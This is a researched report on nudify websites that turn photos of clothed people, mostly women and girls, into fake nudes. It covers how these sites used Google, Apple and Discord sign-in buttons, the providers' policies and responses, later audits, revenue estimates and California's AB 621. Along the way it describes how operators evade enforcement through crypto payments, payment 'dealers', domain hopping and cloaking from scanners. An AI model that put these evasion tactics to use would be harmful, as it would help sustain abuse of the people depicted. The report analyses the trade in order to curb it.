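# Nudify websites and the Google, Apple and Discord sign-in buttons: Wired's August 2024 finding

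## What is a nudify website, and what does a sign-in button do for it?

A nudify website, or undress website, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The user uploads a photo and downloads the result seconds later, often without the knowledge of the person in it. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning nude or sexual images of a real person, authentic or synthetic, that are made or shared without that person's consent. In August 2024 the magazine Wired reported that 16 of the largest nudify websites let people log in with their existing accounts at Google, Apple, Discord or other companies, a finding summarised by the Apple news site 9to5Mac. These companies supply the login buttons under contracts that they can end.

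### How the websites make money

Making a fake nude used to take skill or money. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the practice on the message board 4chan, describes an earlier period when face-swap programs dominated and only skilled users could work them. Others could commission a video on a forum called Mr. Deepfakes for an average of $87.50. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compares that price with an average of $0.64 on the 20 nudify websites in the study. The first price is for a video and the second is presumably for a single image, so the two are not quite comparable, but the drop is still steep.

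Nudify websites typically offer one to five free images, then sell credits at 10 to 50 cents an image or a subscription at roughly $10 to $20 a month. These figures come from *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 websites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation. Nine of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues examined also placed the person in the photo in sexual positions or videos.

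Operators pay affiliates to post links to their websites, with commissions of up to 50 percent of what the customers they recruit spend. One operator claims to have paid out more than $2.6 million. Some websites stamp their name or a referral link on each image, so a user who shares a fake nude also advertises the service. Others rent out their software, which lets the renter open a new nudify website under a new name without building anything.

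The 181 websites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total adds up each website's visitors, so a person who used three of them may be counted three times. The sample includes face-swap and general image-editing services as well as websites built for undressing. Estimates of the money involved are even rougher. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind this abuse, repeats a figure of more than $36 million from Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

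### Who is targeted, and with what harm

The targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. Nineteen of the 20 websites in the study by Gibson and colleagues explicitly focused on undressing women or on the female body. None checked whether the person in the photo had consented. Seven stated that this person should be at least 18, but only in their terms of service, where few users would look.

Many users of nudify websites want images of someone they know rather than a celebrity. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysed online discussions and found posters who wanted to undress a girlfriend, an ex, a sister or a cousin. Sexual gratification was one of several motives. One poster collected images of a teacher to endanger her job, and another planned to leak a fake nude into a woman's group chat while she was "at the peak of her instability". These posts come from forums where people boast,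 and they don't show how common each motive is among paying customers. Schoolboys have also made sexual deepfakes (AI-altered images of real people) of female classmates, which can be child sexual abuse material.

Gibson and colleagues cite research in which victims of image-based sexual abuse suffer harms similar to those of other sexual violence, and they warn that a synthetic image can be as damaging as a real one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed literature that documents psychological distress, loss of privacy and damage to reputation. That literature also describes how the threat of such images discourages women from taking part in public life.

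### How single sign-on works

Single sign-on means logging in to one service with an account held at another. The company that holds the account is the sign-in provider. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* lists login services, along with hosting and domain names, among the "critical service providers" that keep nudify websites running.

Before a sign-in button can work, the website's operator has to register with the provider through a developer account. At Google, the operator opens a project and enters contact details and the address of the page where Google should send people after they log in. According to Google's technical guide, *OpenID Connect*, the operator then receives a client ID, which identifies the website in every later request, and a client secret, which serves as the website's password. Discord's *OAuth2* describes much the same process for Discord, a chat service. Apple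 uses different names for the ID and the secret, and lets an individual register up to 10 website addresses and an organisation up to 100.

Registration binds the operator to the provider's rules. Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024), in force since July 8, 2024, bars applications that enable the creation of illegal media and gives non-consensual pornography as an example. Apple prohibits the use of its button on websites that offer pornography or violate another person's privacy. Google's terms (2021) are more general: developers may not promote illegal activity, violate other people's rights, or abuse or harass anyone. A nudify website plainly breaks Apple's and Discord's rules. Showing that it breaks Google's requires an argument, though not a difficult one.

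Suppose a man with a Google account opens a nudify website and clicks "Sign in with Google". The website's server generates a random string, keeps a copy and sends his browser to Google with that string, the client ID, the return address and a list of the data it requests, typically his email address and an account identifier. Google compares the return address with the one on file and refuses the request if they differ. If they match and he has not yet logged in to Google, he does so on Google's own page, and the nudify website never receives his password. He then sees Google's consent screen, which shows who is requesting his data and what they will receive.

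When he approves, Google sends his browser back to the return address with the random string and a one-time code. The website's server checks the string against its copy to guard against forged logins. It then sends the code, client ID and secret directly to Google in exchange for an ID token, a short record digitally signed by Google. The token contains a permanent identifier for his Google account and, because the website requested it, his email address. The server looks up the identifier in the website's database. On his first visit it finds no match, so it creates a user record, adds any free credits the operator offers and logs him in. The next time he clicks the button, the server uses the same identifier to find that record.

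A sign-in button makes signing up more convenient for users. Apple says people who use its button can skip filling out forms, verifying their email address and choosing a password. They can also give the website a random email address that forwards to their real one, which would appeal to anyone who doesn't want to give a nudify service their name.

Each step removed from registration leaves one fewer point at which a customer might give up. Google advises websites to create accounts automatically for new users, and recommends its official button for a "consistent and trustworthy user experience". Gibson and colleagues argue that mainstream companies lend nudify websites their credibility, and Wired called the effect a "veneer of credibility". This is a reasonable reading of how the pages look, but Gibson and colleagues examined the websites and not their users, so their study does not show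 how many people a logo reassured. Google and Discord both forbid developers to suggest that the company endorses them, but the permitted button still puts the company's logo on the page.

The provider, for its part, obtains a record of who registered and the power to cancel the registration.

### Does anyone check the website first?

Under Google's current rules, a website's sign-in button can work without anyone at the company looking at the site. Google's *OAuth App Verification* requires review only for developers who request sensitive kinds of data, which a plain login does not. An operator who wants the website's name and logo on the consent screen must pass a lighter check. According to Google's *Submit for brand verification*, software usually completes this check within minutes, and a manual review, if needed, takes two or three working days. The applicant must prove control of the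 domain and provide a privacy policy and a public home page that describes the service. Google tells applicants to follow its terms, and its trust and safety staff may send questions. But the published steps mostly concern whether the operator describes the website accurately, so a harmful service could satisfy most of them with an honest description.

The check can be strict about names. In *Brand verification*, a post on a Google forum, a developer reports being rejected four times, with a mismatched app name as the last remaining problem. Meanwhile, the consent screen showed the website's address instead of its name, which is a minor drawback for an operator who never applies.

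Discord requires approval for access to some kinds of data, such as information about a user's private messages, but lists no such requirement for the identity and email address that a login needs. Under its *Developer Terms of Service* (2024), Discord may review an application "in various circumstances", such as when its use passes a certain threshold or when Discord wants to check compliance. A website can therefore have a working Discord sign-in button long before anyone at Discord examines the site.

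Apple's practice is harder to establish because its instructions conflict. Apple tells developers that they need an app in the App Store before they can put the button on a website. Since Apple reviews apps before publishing them, its staff would at least have seen a related product. Yet the registration instructions mention only an App ID and describe no review of the website. In *Sign in with Apple for web*, a developer raises the contradiction on Apple's forum after support staff pointed back to the same documents. *Notes on Sign In with Apple*, a programmer's account from the button's early days, records that it worked without a published app at the time. Apple's systems may therefore enforce less than its written rule requires.

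### What the provider can see

Even without a review, the provider holds the operator's contact details, the website's address and the return address. These details are useful because owners in this trade often hide their identities. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 144 of the 181 domains it studied concealed their owners in public registration records. But the operator supplies the contact details and may give false ones. The provider also handles each login, although what it keeps varies. Apple sees a login to a website in Safari in order to confirm it, but says it keeps no history of which websites a person signs in to or when.

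The uploaded photos go from the user's browser to the website's server. The login does not send them through Google, Apple or Discord, so those companies cannot learn from the login whose photo someone uploaded or what image the website made from it.

A sign-in provider can recognise the business without seeing the photos. Seventeen of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues visited displayed nude imagery, and half let visitors browse non-consensual images without an account. An employee who opened the registered address would usually have understood at once what the website sold. Google reserves the right to open and use a developer's website as part of its monitoring.

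### What revocation breaks

All three companies can switch off their sign-in buttons. Google may suspend a developer without notice if it reasonably believes the developer has broken its terms, and Apple may disable its button on a website for any reason at any time. Discord may close the developer account or cancel only the credentials. Once the provider stops accepting the client ID, it sends back no code or token, so the login fails even if the operator leaves the button on the page. Customers can then no longer use the button to register or log in. A single removal may affect several websites, since one developer account can cover many addresses and the same people often run more than one nudify website.

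When a provider disables its sign-in button, the rest of the business keeps running. The operator or other companies run the image generator and payment system and hold the stored photos and customers' credits. People who have already logged in probably stay logged in for a while, because the website manages its own sessions. The operator can add another provider's button or an ordinary password form, then email existing customers about it. Four of the 20 websites never required a login, even from people who bought credits. Google's and Discord's terms require a developer to stop using their logos and delete certain data after termination, but neither company can delete that data from the operator's database itself.

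Apple users who hid their email addresses are harder for an operator to win back, because Apple forwards mail to them only from senders registered under the developer's account. An operator who loses that account presumably loses contact with these users.

An operator can also try to register again under another name. Discord forbids developers to re-create an application that it has removed, but it can enforce this rule only if somebody notices the new registration. With a new Google registration, the website's server would automatically match old customers to their existing records, because the identifier belongs to the user's Google account and never changes. Apple gives each developer a different identifier for the same person, so an operator with a new Apple developer account would have to match old customers to their records some other way.

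## What did Wired find, and how did the companies respond?

Wired published its finding on August 29, 2024. Google's sign-in button appeared on all 16 nudify websites, and most offered at least one other company's button. Wired asked the six companies involved for comment.

| Company | Websites with its button | Reply to Wired |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 16 | Takes action against developers when it finds violations of its terms |
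| Discord | 13 | Had removed the developer accounts |
| Apple | 6 | Had removed the developer accounts |
| X, formerly Twitter | 3 | No reply |
| Patreon, a membership service for artists and other creators | 2 | Prohibits accounts that allow people to create explicit imagery |
| Line, a messaging app | 2 | Was investigating, but could not comment on specific websites |

Two Apple news sites, 9to5Mac and AppleInsider (in *Deepfake-generating AI websites blocked from using Sign in with Apple*), summarise most of these figures and replies.

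### How much the count shows

The figures add up to 42 buttons, an average of 2.6 per website. Every website had Google's button and 13 also had Discord's, so at least 13 offered two or more. Six had Apple's and only three lacked Discord's, so at least three offered Google's, Discord's and Apple's. Having several buttons is convenient for customers, and an operator who loses one provider may still have another.

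Neither summary gives the number of websites Wired examined, so the share that had the buttons is unknown. Sixteen would be 80% of 20 websites but only 8% of 200. Wired described the 16 as among the biggest nudify websites, so the share may have been different among smaller ones.

The count also doesn't measure how many people used the buttons or how many registered with an email address and password instead. One developer account can cover several websites, so the six Apple buttons may have belonged to fewer than six developers.

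San Francisco's city attorney announced a lawsuit against the owners of 16 nudify websites on August 15, two weeks before Wired's article. A later article by Al Landes, *Lawsuit Reveals “Nudify” Websites Exploiting Google, Apple, and Discord Sign-On Systems*, wrongly credited the lawsuit, rather than Wired, with exposing the use of the sign-in buttons. Landes also wrote that Apple and Discord had yet to address the issue publicly, although both had answered Wired.

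The San Francisco City Attorney's press release announcing the case, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), doesn't mention sign-in buttons. The public version of the lawsuit omits the websites' names, according to GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes*. Both groups of 16 came from the most popular nudify websites, so they probably overlap, but they aren't necessarily the same.

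### What the replies left open

Apple and Discord supplied 19 of the 42 sign-in buttons. Even if both companies removed every account involved, all 16 websites would still have Google's button unless Google acted too. Neither summary reports that Google did.

According to 9to5Mac, Apple immediately terminated all the developer accounts used in this way. 9to5Mac also quotes a more modest passage from Wired, in which Apple and Discord said they had removed the accounts connected to the websites. Neither summary gives the number of accounts or indicates that the two companies then looked for other nudify websites among their developers.

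Google committed to less than Apple and Discord. It described what it does when it finds a violation but did not accept that these websites had committed one. AppleInsider took the reply to mean that Google would follow Apple and Discord wherever developers had broken its terms. The reply could equally have been a standard statement that led to no removals.

Patreon responded by stating a rule, and the summaries do not mention any action against the two websites. Neither summary reports the outcome of Line's investigation. X did not respond, so it is unknown what happened to its three sign-in buttons.

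Many of the websites also displayed Visa and Mastercard logos. A Mastercard spokesperson said that purchases of "nonconsensual deepfake content are not allowed on our network", and the company said it was prepared to take further action. A card logo is weaker evidence than a working sign-in button because anyone can paste a logo onto a payment page, while the button works only while the provider accepts the website's registration.

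### Which rules did the websites break?

Discord's ban on applications that help create "illegal media", such as non-consensual pornography, fits the case most closely. It took effect seven weeks before Wired's article. The ban applies even if the images are made outside Discord, because Discord defines an application to include any website that uses its developer services. A separate rule forbids applications that enable harassment, on Discord or elsewhere.

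When choosing a penalty, Discord considers how common the violations are and whether the developer enabled them intentionally. Those factors matter for a general image editor that a few customers misuse, but they offer little help to a website whose main product is undressing people in photos.

Apple bans pornography and violations of privacy on websites that use its button, and it also bans violations of another person's "publicity" rights, meaning the right to control the commercial use of one's name or likeness. A nudify website sells sexual images made from a person's likeness, so it arguably breaks the publicity rule too. Apple's guidelines are undated, and their wording may have been slightly different in August 2024.

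Google's more general terms did not specifically ban pornography, but they forbade developers to "encourage or promote" violations of other people's rights or to knowingly enable their users to break the law. One website in the San Francisco lawsuit advertised itself as a way to skip dating a woman and just "get her nudes". Its operator was plainly encouraging customers to violate someone's rights.

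Google's bans on abuse and on promoting violations of other people's rights apply even when no crime has been committed. This weakens the better defence the operator could offer, that not every customer was necessarily breaking the law because laws on making sexual images of adults differ from place to place. The operator could also argue that Google's service only logged people in, while separate software made the images, but this is a weak defence because customers used the login to reach that software.

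Google told Wired that it acts when it finds violations, but its terms also allow it to end a developer's access "for any reason and at any time". It was therefore free to end access for all 16 websites without establishing a violation.

The companies could also have done more than switch off the buttons. Google and Discord both reserve the right to tell account holders who have used a website's login that the site's access has ended. Discord may also report a developer to the police. Neither summary of Wired's article mentions any such step.

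### Could the companies have found the websites themselves?

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University in England, criticised the companies for a lack of basic moderation. On this view, they should have noticed their buttons on some of the largest nudify websites without a journalist telling them.

The best defense of the providers is that sign-in is a self-service tool. A vast number of websites use it, and nearly all are ordinary shops, games, forums and the like. If staff had to approve each one, every small developer would have to wait because of a few abusive operators. The providers therefore publish rules and act when someone reports a violation, as Apple and Discord did here.

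Advance review can also miss abusive apps. Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, yet reporters at 404 Media, a technology news outlet, found apps there whose advertisements promised non-consensual nude images. Apple removed three of them, but only after the reporters sent it links to the apps and their advertisements. 404 Media concluded that Apple had been unable to find the apps itself. Advance review is even less reliable for websites, because an operator can change the home page after passing.

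This reply works well against a demand that staff inspect every website before its button goes live, but less well given what operators have to disclose. Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* require even a website that uses Google only for login to have a public home page that describes the service. Google's *Verification requirements* add that the page cannot be only a login form.

An operator who follows these rules therefore has to publish a description of the business at an address Google has on file. Disguising the business would break a separate rule against misrepresentation, for which Google can revoke access. These are Google's current requirements, and some details may have changed since 2024.

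Google's automated check of a website's name and branding is mostly about accuracy, and Google's documents conflict on whether every website must pass it. The *OAuth 2.0 Policies* require the check for every publicly available service, but the *OAuth App Verification Help Center* makes it optional for websites with a plain login.

Apple and Discord likewise have the website's address on file. Discord can also require developers to give details of what their application does, which they must keep accurate, and can periodically ask them to certify their compliance.

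A provider could use these records to look for known nudify websites without inspecting all the others. It could list the most visited nudify websites, search its registrations for their addresses and have an employee open each match. Wired identified the 16 websites without access to any provider's registration records. The providers could have started from the same websites and then used their records to find other addresses registered under the same developer accounts.

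Such a search would miss new and obscure websites, and operators could respond by moving to new domains. Services that undress people as one feature among many would require more judgement. But Wired's 16 were large websites built specifically to make fake nudes, so they should have been easy cases. Apple and Discord had removed the accounts by the time they answered Wired, so they evidently didn't need long to decide that these websites broke the rules.

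Heavy use could also have alerted Discord, which may review an application once it reaches a certain level of use. A popular nudify website might well have reached that level, but without login figures it is impossible to tell whether any of the 13 did.

Google already reviews developers much more closely when they request sensitive data, such as access to a person's calendar. The developer must submit a video demonstrating the service and justify each kind of data requested. For the most sensitive kinds, an approved assessor must also examine the service's security every year. Google can presumably manage these reviews because far fewer developers ask for such data than for a plain login. The reviews are designed to keep developers from misusing the data of people who log in with Google, but nudify websites harm the people in the uploaded photos, who may never have visited the site.

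The same gap weakens the argument that providers act on reports. The woman in the photo often doesn't know that the image exists, let alone which website made it or which company's account the customer used to log in. The customer knows all of this but has little reason to complain. Discord requires developers to give their users a way to report violations and to review those reports, so the operator of a nudify website would handle complaints about its own business. Discord also invites anyone who finds a prohibited application to report it to Discord directly. In practice, the people most likely to do so are journalists and researchers who search for these websites.

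In a July 2026 statement to 9to5Mac, Apple said it had "proactively rejected" many nudify apps from its App Store and removed others, some after users flagged them. Apple's staff routinely look at each app during app review, but registering a website's login has no obvious equivalent, so the statement doesn't show that Apple searches its sign-in registrations in the same way.

Google had an especially clear opportunity to act after August 2024, because Wired had told it about the problem and its sign-in button was on every website in Wired's count. Yet in late 2025, people could still log in with Google on six of ten leading nudify websites, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

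## Did nudify websites stop using the buttons?

Google's button remained common. Researchers found it on about six in ten nudify websites in each of three counts, in July 2024, July 2025 and late 2025. The counts cover different websites, so they can't show whether Google acted against the 16 in Wired's article. There seems to be no public count of Apple's or Discord's buttons after the two companies removed the developer accounts.

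### A count from just before Wired's article

The earliest count comes from Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, the conference version of the 20-website study cited above. The researchers asked non-governmental organisations for lists of websites and searched Google for articles ranking the "top" nudify apps. They stopped after three articles because they were finding no new names. By then they had 24 websites, four of which were offline by July 2024. This method favours websites that customers could easily find, and would tend to miss any that attract customers mainly through advertisements or private chat groups.

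The researchers opened each website in a private browser window from the United States and worked through its pages as a new customer would, but without uploading photos. Two of them examined the first ten websites separately and then compared notes. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. One of the two then examined the other ten alone. The paper doesn't list login options among the items used to calculate the kappa score, but a sign-in button is hard to misread.

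Twelve of the 20 websites accepted Google accounts, four accepted Discord, three accepted Apple and one accepted Twitter. The researchers created accounts with Google on all 12 websites that offered it, so those buttons worked. They registered by email on five more. The other three gave customers a login or a key only after they paid. Google sign-in was therefore available on 12 (71%) of the 17 websites where a visitor could open an account without paying.

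Wired's figures look very different, although the two counts were only weeks apart. Wired found Discord's button on 13 websites, while Gibson and colleagues found it on four. At least nine of Wired's 13 were therefore either missing from the sample of 20 or had only just added the button. Neither count covers every nudify website, and Gibson and colleagues warn that theirs covers only the 20 they studied.

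### Two counts from 2025

In July 2025 Indicator published an audit of 85 nudify websites. The investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos led the team, which reviewed the websites by hand, inspected source code and used data from outside services. Google sign-in was available on 53 of the 85 websites (62%), though some press reports say 54 (64%).

Wired's list had 16 websites, so at least 37 of these 53 were not on it. Some of the 37 may have been old websites at new addresses, but their operators would have had to register those addresses with Google. Unless many of the 53 buttons didn't work, dozens of nudify websites not on Wired's list could use Google's login almost a year after Wired had asked the company about the problem.

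Indicator's later figure, six of ten leading websites in late 2025, appears to come from BuiltWith, a service that scans websites to identify the software and outside services they use.

| Date | Source | Websites | With Google sign-in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gibson and colleagues | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| July 2025 | Lakatos | 85 | 53 | 62% |
| Late 2025 | Indicator | 10 | 6 | 60% |

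### How much the similar shares show

Two counts made after August 2024 found Google sign-in on about 60% of nudify websites. This is good evidence that the button stayed common, since such counts would be very surprising if Google had withdrawn it from most of the sites or if most operators had dropped it.

They are much weaker evidence that nothing changed, partly because two of the samples are so small. One website moves the share by five percentage points in the group of 20 and by ten in the group of ten. Even if both samples had been random, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 39% to 78% in July 2024 and from about 31% to 83% in late 2025, wide enough to include a substantial fall or rise. The samples were also not random. Gibson and colleagues chose websites that lists and articles recommended, while Indicator's later check covered only leading ones.

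In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for the network analysis firm Graphika, Patane found that operators regularly run several domains and redirect visitors between them. In one case, 20 Facebook pages advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all of which led to websites with the same layout. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 nudify websites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains with matching browser icons, which suggests that the same people run the domains in each group. A count of domains may therefore include one business several times or miss one that has moved.

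The share of websites with Google sign-in could have stayed steady for several reasons. Google may have done nothing. It may have ended access for some websites, whose operators then registered again or lost their customers to new websites with the same button. It may even have cut off all 16 websites in Wired's report, which could all be among the 32 of 85 websites in the July 2025 audit that had no Google sign-in.

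Someone would have to follow the same websites over time to choose between these possibilities. That is feasible for at least the 20 websites Gibson and colleagues studied, because they kept screenshots and consider requests for access from researchers, companies and policymakers. They took the screenshots of four of the websites in September 2024, after Wired's article, but say they had evaluated all 20 live in July.

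A button can stay on the page after Google has disabled it. Source code and scans can show that an operator installed Google's login, but only an attempt to log in shows that Google still accepts the website. Gibson and colleagues tried logging in in July 2024, but the 2025 figures may include some disabled buttons, though an operator has little reason to keep a button that gives every customer an error message.

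Scans can also miss working buttons. Patane found that some advertised domains were coded to show automated visitors a harmless page while sending people to the real service. A scanner that received the harmless page would find no sign-in button.

All three counts weight a website with a few thousand visitors the same as one with millions, so 60% of websites could account for much more or much less than 60% of logins.

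### Apple and Discord after August 2024

There is much less evidence about Apple and Discord. Gibson and colleagues found three websites with Apple's button and four with Discord's, which gives a baseline, but the figures Indicator published in 2025 are about Google. AppleInsider reported in its headline that the websites had been "blocked from using Sign in with Apple", based on what Apple told Wired. No outside researcher seems to have checked since.

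Apple and Discord said they had removed the accounts, so their buttons probably became rarer on these websites, at least for a while. It is unknown whether the operators registered again, or whether other nudify websites had either company's button all along.

Later research on the two companies covers their other services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimates that links on Discord led to about 47,000 visits to the ten most popular websites in its sample between December 2025 and February 2026, less than 1% of their visits from social media. People on Discord were still sharing links to these websites, but sharing a link doesn't require a developer account, so the estimate doesn't show whether the websites still used Discord's login.

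Apple's app store has had more attention than its sign-in button. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, set up test accounts for a 13-year-old boy and downloaded dozens of nudify apps from Apple's and Google's stores for its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). This is a reason to doubt that Apple keeps such businesses out of its services in general, but it is not evidence about the sign-in button.

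### No count from 2026

There also seems to be no public count from 2026 of nudify websites with Google's button. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, published in February 2026, still relies on the July 2025 count of 53 out of 85 websites.

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran an automated survey of 181 nudify websites, but it doesn't report how many offered a Google login. The survey recorded who had registered each domain, who had issued its security certificate and what software the website used. It detected Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing the tracking and advertising code on a page, on 93 of the websites, so many were still using at least one Google service.

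A September 2026 study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined websites that display sexual deepfakes made without consent, whereas nudify websites make them. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), the researchers checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026, found 38 websites dedicated to these images, and identified the companies that provided hosting, security certificates, advertising and email. A website that only displays images has less need for customer accounts, so even a count of sign-in buttons on these sites would be weak evidence about nudify websites.

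### Did the websites lose visitors?

The websites kept their audience. Indicator's ten leading websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best-known nudify websites had 1.98 million visits to its main address that month, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. If it was one of the ten, the other nine together probably lost visitors, and traffic would have shifted considerably between websites even though the total rose only slightly.

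The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported much larger figures. Its total was about 40 million monthly visitors across 181 websites, and the most popular site had more than 9 million. The top ten received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. That is roughly five times the October figure for Indicator's ten.

Traffic is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in two months. The Institute's broader sample includes general image editors, some of whose visitors presumably came for ordinary edits, whereas Indicator selected websites that sell fake nudes. The Institute's numbers are also estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, and SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the 181 websites.

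Comparisons over longer periods have similar problems. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in one month of 2023 across 34 providers of fake nudes. The Institute's 40 million is two thirds higher, but its sample has more than five times as many websites. The Institute concludes that the market has grown since 2023, which is plausible, but the difference between the two totals doesn't measure that growth.

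These figures also can't show whether the websites lost customers because of the removals by Apple and Discord. Finding out would require traffic data for the affected websites from shortly before and after August 2024, and the number of people who had used each button. The providers have the login records, and the website operators know how many customers they lost, but neither group has published this information.

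### How much money do they make?

According to a July 2025 news report on SpaceDaily, Indicator estimated that 18 of the 85 websites it examined made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months to May 2025. Doubling that gives $5.2 million to $36.8 million a year, so the widely repeated figure of $36 million a year is close to the top of the range. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* puts the trade at "over" $36 million, which treats that high estimate as a minimum.

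But the range appears to cover only 18 websites, so the total for all 85 could be higher. The 18 were presumably among the larger ones, so the other 67 would add less per website.

For a rough comparison, one operator claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million. Its commissions go up to 40%, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, so if the claim is true, the customers those affiliates recruited must have spent at least $6.5 million. That excludes spending by customers who arrived on their own. But the operator doesn't say how many years the total covers, and it uses the claim to attract new affiliates. Patane, who reports what is apparently the same claim, could not verify it.

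## Would refusing sign-in stop these websites, and does any law require it?

Refusing sign-in would make nudify websites less convenient, but it would probably close very few of them. Customers can often register by email, and some websites don't ask for an account. A 2025 California law may require Google, Apple and Discord to cut off a nudify website within 30 days of receiving evidence about it.

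### Can customers get in without the button?

Gibson and colleagues list sign-in providers among the possible chokepoints for nudify websites. A chokepoint is a service that many abusive websites depend on and few companies supply, so refusing it could hinder them all. Research on email spam offers a precedent. Investigators found that three banks processed all the profits of one spam network, and they used that discovery to halt the network.

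Few companies supply sign-in buttons, but nudify websites don't depend heavily on them. Of the 20 websites in the study by Gibson and colleagues, eight did not use Google's button, and most of those eight offered email registration instead. Four of the 20 required no login.

On ten of the 20 websites, visitors needed an account only when they tried to buy something or generate an image. By then they had seen what the site offered and decided to try it, so many would presumably fill out a short form rather than leave.

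Nobody seems to have measured how many customers would give up without the sign-in buttons. Casual users would probably be the most likely to, while a man who wants a fake nude of a particular colleague has a stronger reason to spend another minute confirming an email address. Even a small drop in customers would prevent some abuse, though, and refusing these websites would be very little burden for a sign-in provider.

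### Payment and hosting

Other companies supply services that these websites would find harder to do without than sign-in. The table's rows describe different samples because the figures come from Gibson and colleagues, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the July 2025 audit cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

| Service | Websites using it | What an operator could do after a refusal |
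|---|---|---|
| Google sign-in | 53 of 85 | Offer email registration or another company's button |
| PayPal | 8 of 20 | Take cryptocurrency |
| Credit cards | 7 of 20 | Take cryptocurrency, or card payments through an intermediary |
| Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects websites from attack | 104 of 181 | Move to a competitor |
| Namecheap, which registers domain names | 65 of 181 | Register a new name elsewhere |

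All 20 websites in the study by Gibson and colleagues charged for at least some features. Seventeen accepted cryptocurrency, which let them collect money without banks, and five of those accepted nothing else. Four offered discounts of 10 to 20 percent for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that many customers would rather pay by other means.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 websites and found that some "pay by card" options go through an intermediary that settles the payment in cryptocurrency. One website with more than a million monthly visitors recruits "dealers", who take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, then forward it. The website advertises dealer earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. An operator who could easily take ordinary payments would have little reason to set up such a system, so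 refusals by payment companies probably cause operators real trouble, though they evidently haven't closed this website.

Losing a web host is more serious, because the website goes offline until the operator finds another. About three quarters of the 181 websites the Institute studied rely on either Cloudflare or the web host Vercel. If both companies refused to serve these websites, they would disrupt much of the trade at once. But the Institute warns that operators use software that lets them move quickly, so providers would have to coordinate and keep refusing.

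Some operators also depend on others for their image generators. Five of the 20 websites in the study by Gibson and colleagues rent out their generators, at prices from $20 to $299. If one of these suppliers went offline, several websites could have nothing to sell until they found a replacement.

Replacements can appear quickly. In April 2025 Civitai, a website where people share AI models, banned models that depict real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites reporting that users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing website.

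### Why Mr. Deepfakes closed

Mr. Deepfakes, a forum where people commissioned face-swap videos, is the clearest example of a site that closed permanently after a provider refused it service. It had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025. Its operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had ended service permanently and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. They didn't name the provider, and nobody outside the forum seems to have confirmed their explanation.

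If the explanation is true, the data loss probably mattered more than the refusal, because an operator with a complete backup could have moved to another provider. No new provider could restore the years of videos, posts and user accounts that made the forum valuable.

Losing the same provider would probably do less lasting damage to a nudify website than it did to Mr. Deepfakes, because customers supply their own photos and download the results, and the operator can reinstall or rent the image generator.

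A sign-in provider can't cause this kind of loss, because it doesn't store the website's files. Refusing sign-in or card payments makes a website less convenient to use, while refusing hosting or a domain name can take it offline for a time. A website is most likely to close permanently when its operator loses something irreplaceable or decides that rebuilding isn't worth the trouble.

Refusing sign-in would do the most good if hosting and payment companies cut off the websites at about the same time. An operator would then have to replace all three services while customers looked elsewhere, which would be much harder than replacing them one by one over a year.

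### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), usually called AB 621, is the law that comes closest to requiring sign-in providers to act. It covers companies that provide a service that "enables the ongoing operation" of a website whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes.

If a nudify website with Google's sign-in button makes a fake nude of a woman, she can send Google evidence through the email address or reporting process that it displays for customers. She must name the website, describe the service that Google provides to it and give her contact details. If Google doesn't take all necessary steps to stop providing the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse.

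She could then sue Google and ask for between $1,500 and $50,000, or up to $250,000 if Google acted with malice, instead of proving the amount of her losses. A public prosecutor can send the same kind of notice and seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without showing actual harm.

All of this depends on whether a sign-in button "enables the ongoing operation" of a nudify website. That phrase is broad, and the law exempts internet service providers that merely carry traffic, but not login services.

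The bill's history mostly supports a broad reading too. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sponsored it because earlier law allowed "enablers of bad actors to profit off deepfake pornography with impunity", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), an analysis for legislators. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the 30-day rule but welcomed changes that limited it to ongoing services. Those changes were meant to spare companies that no longer had a contract to end, but a company whose sign-in button still works on a nudify website does have one.

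These websites can operate without a provider's sign-in button, as many already do. That makes refusing sign-in a weak way to stop them, and it is also the provider's best argument against liability. Legislators also narrowed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), the original version covered anyone who provided services to a nudify website, whether or not those services enabled it to operate.

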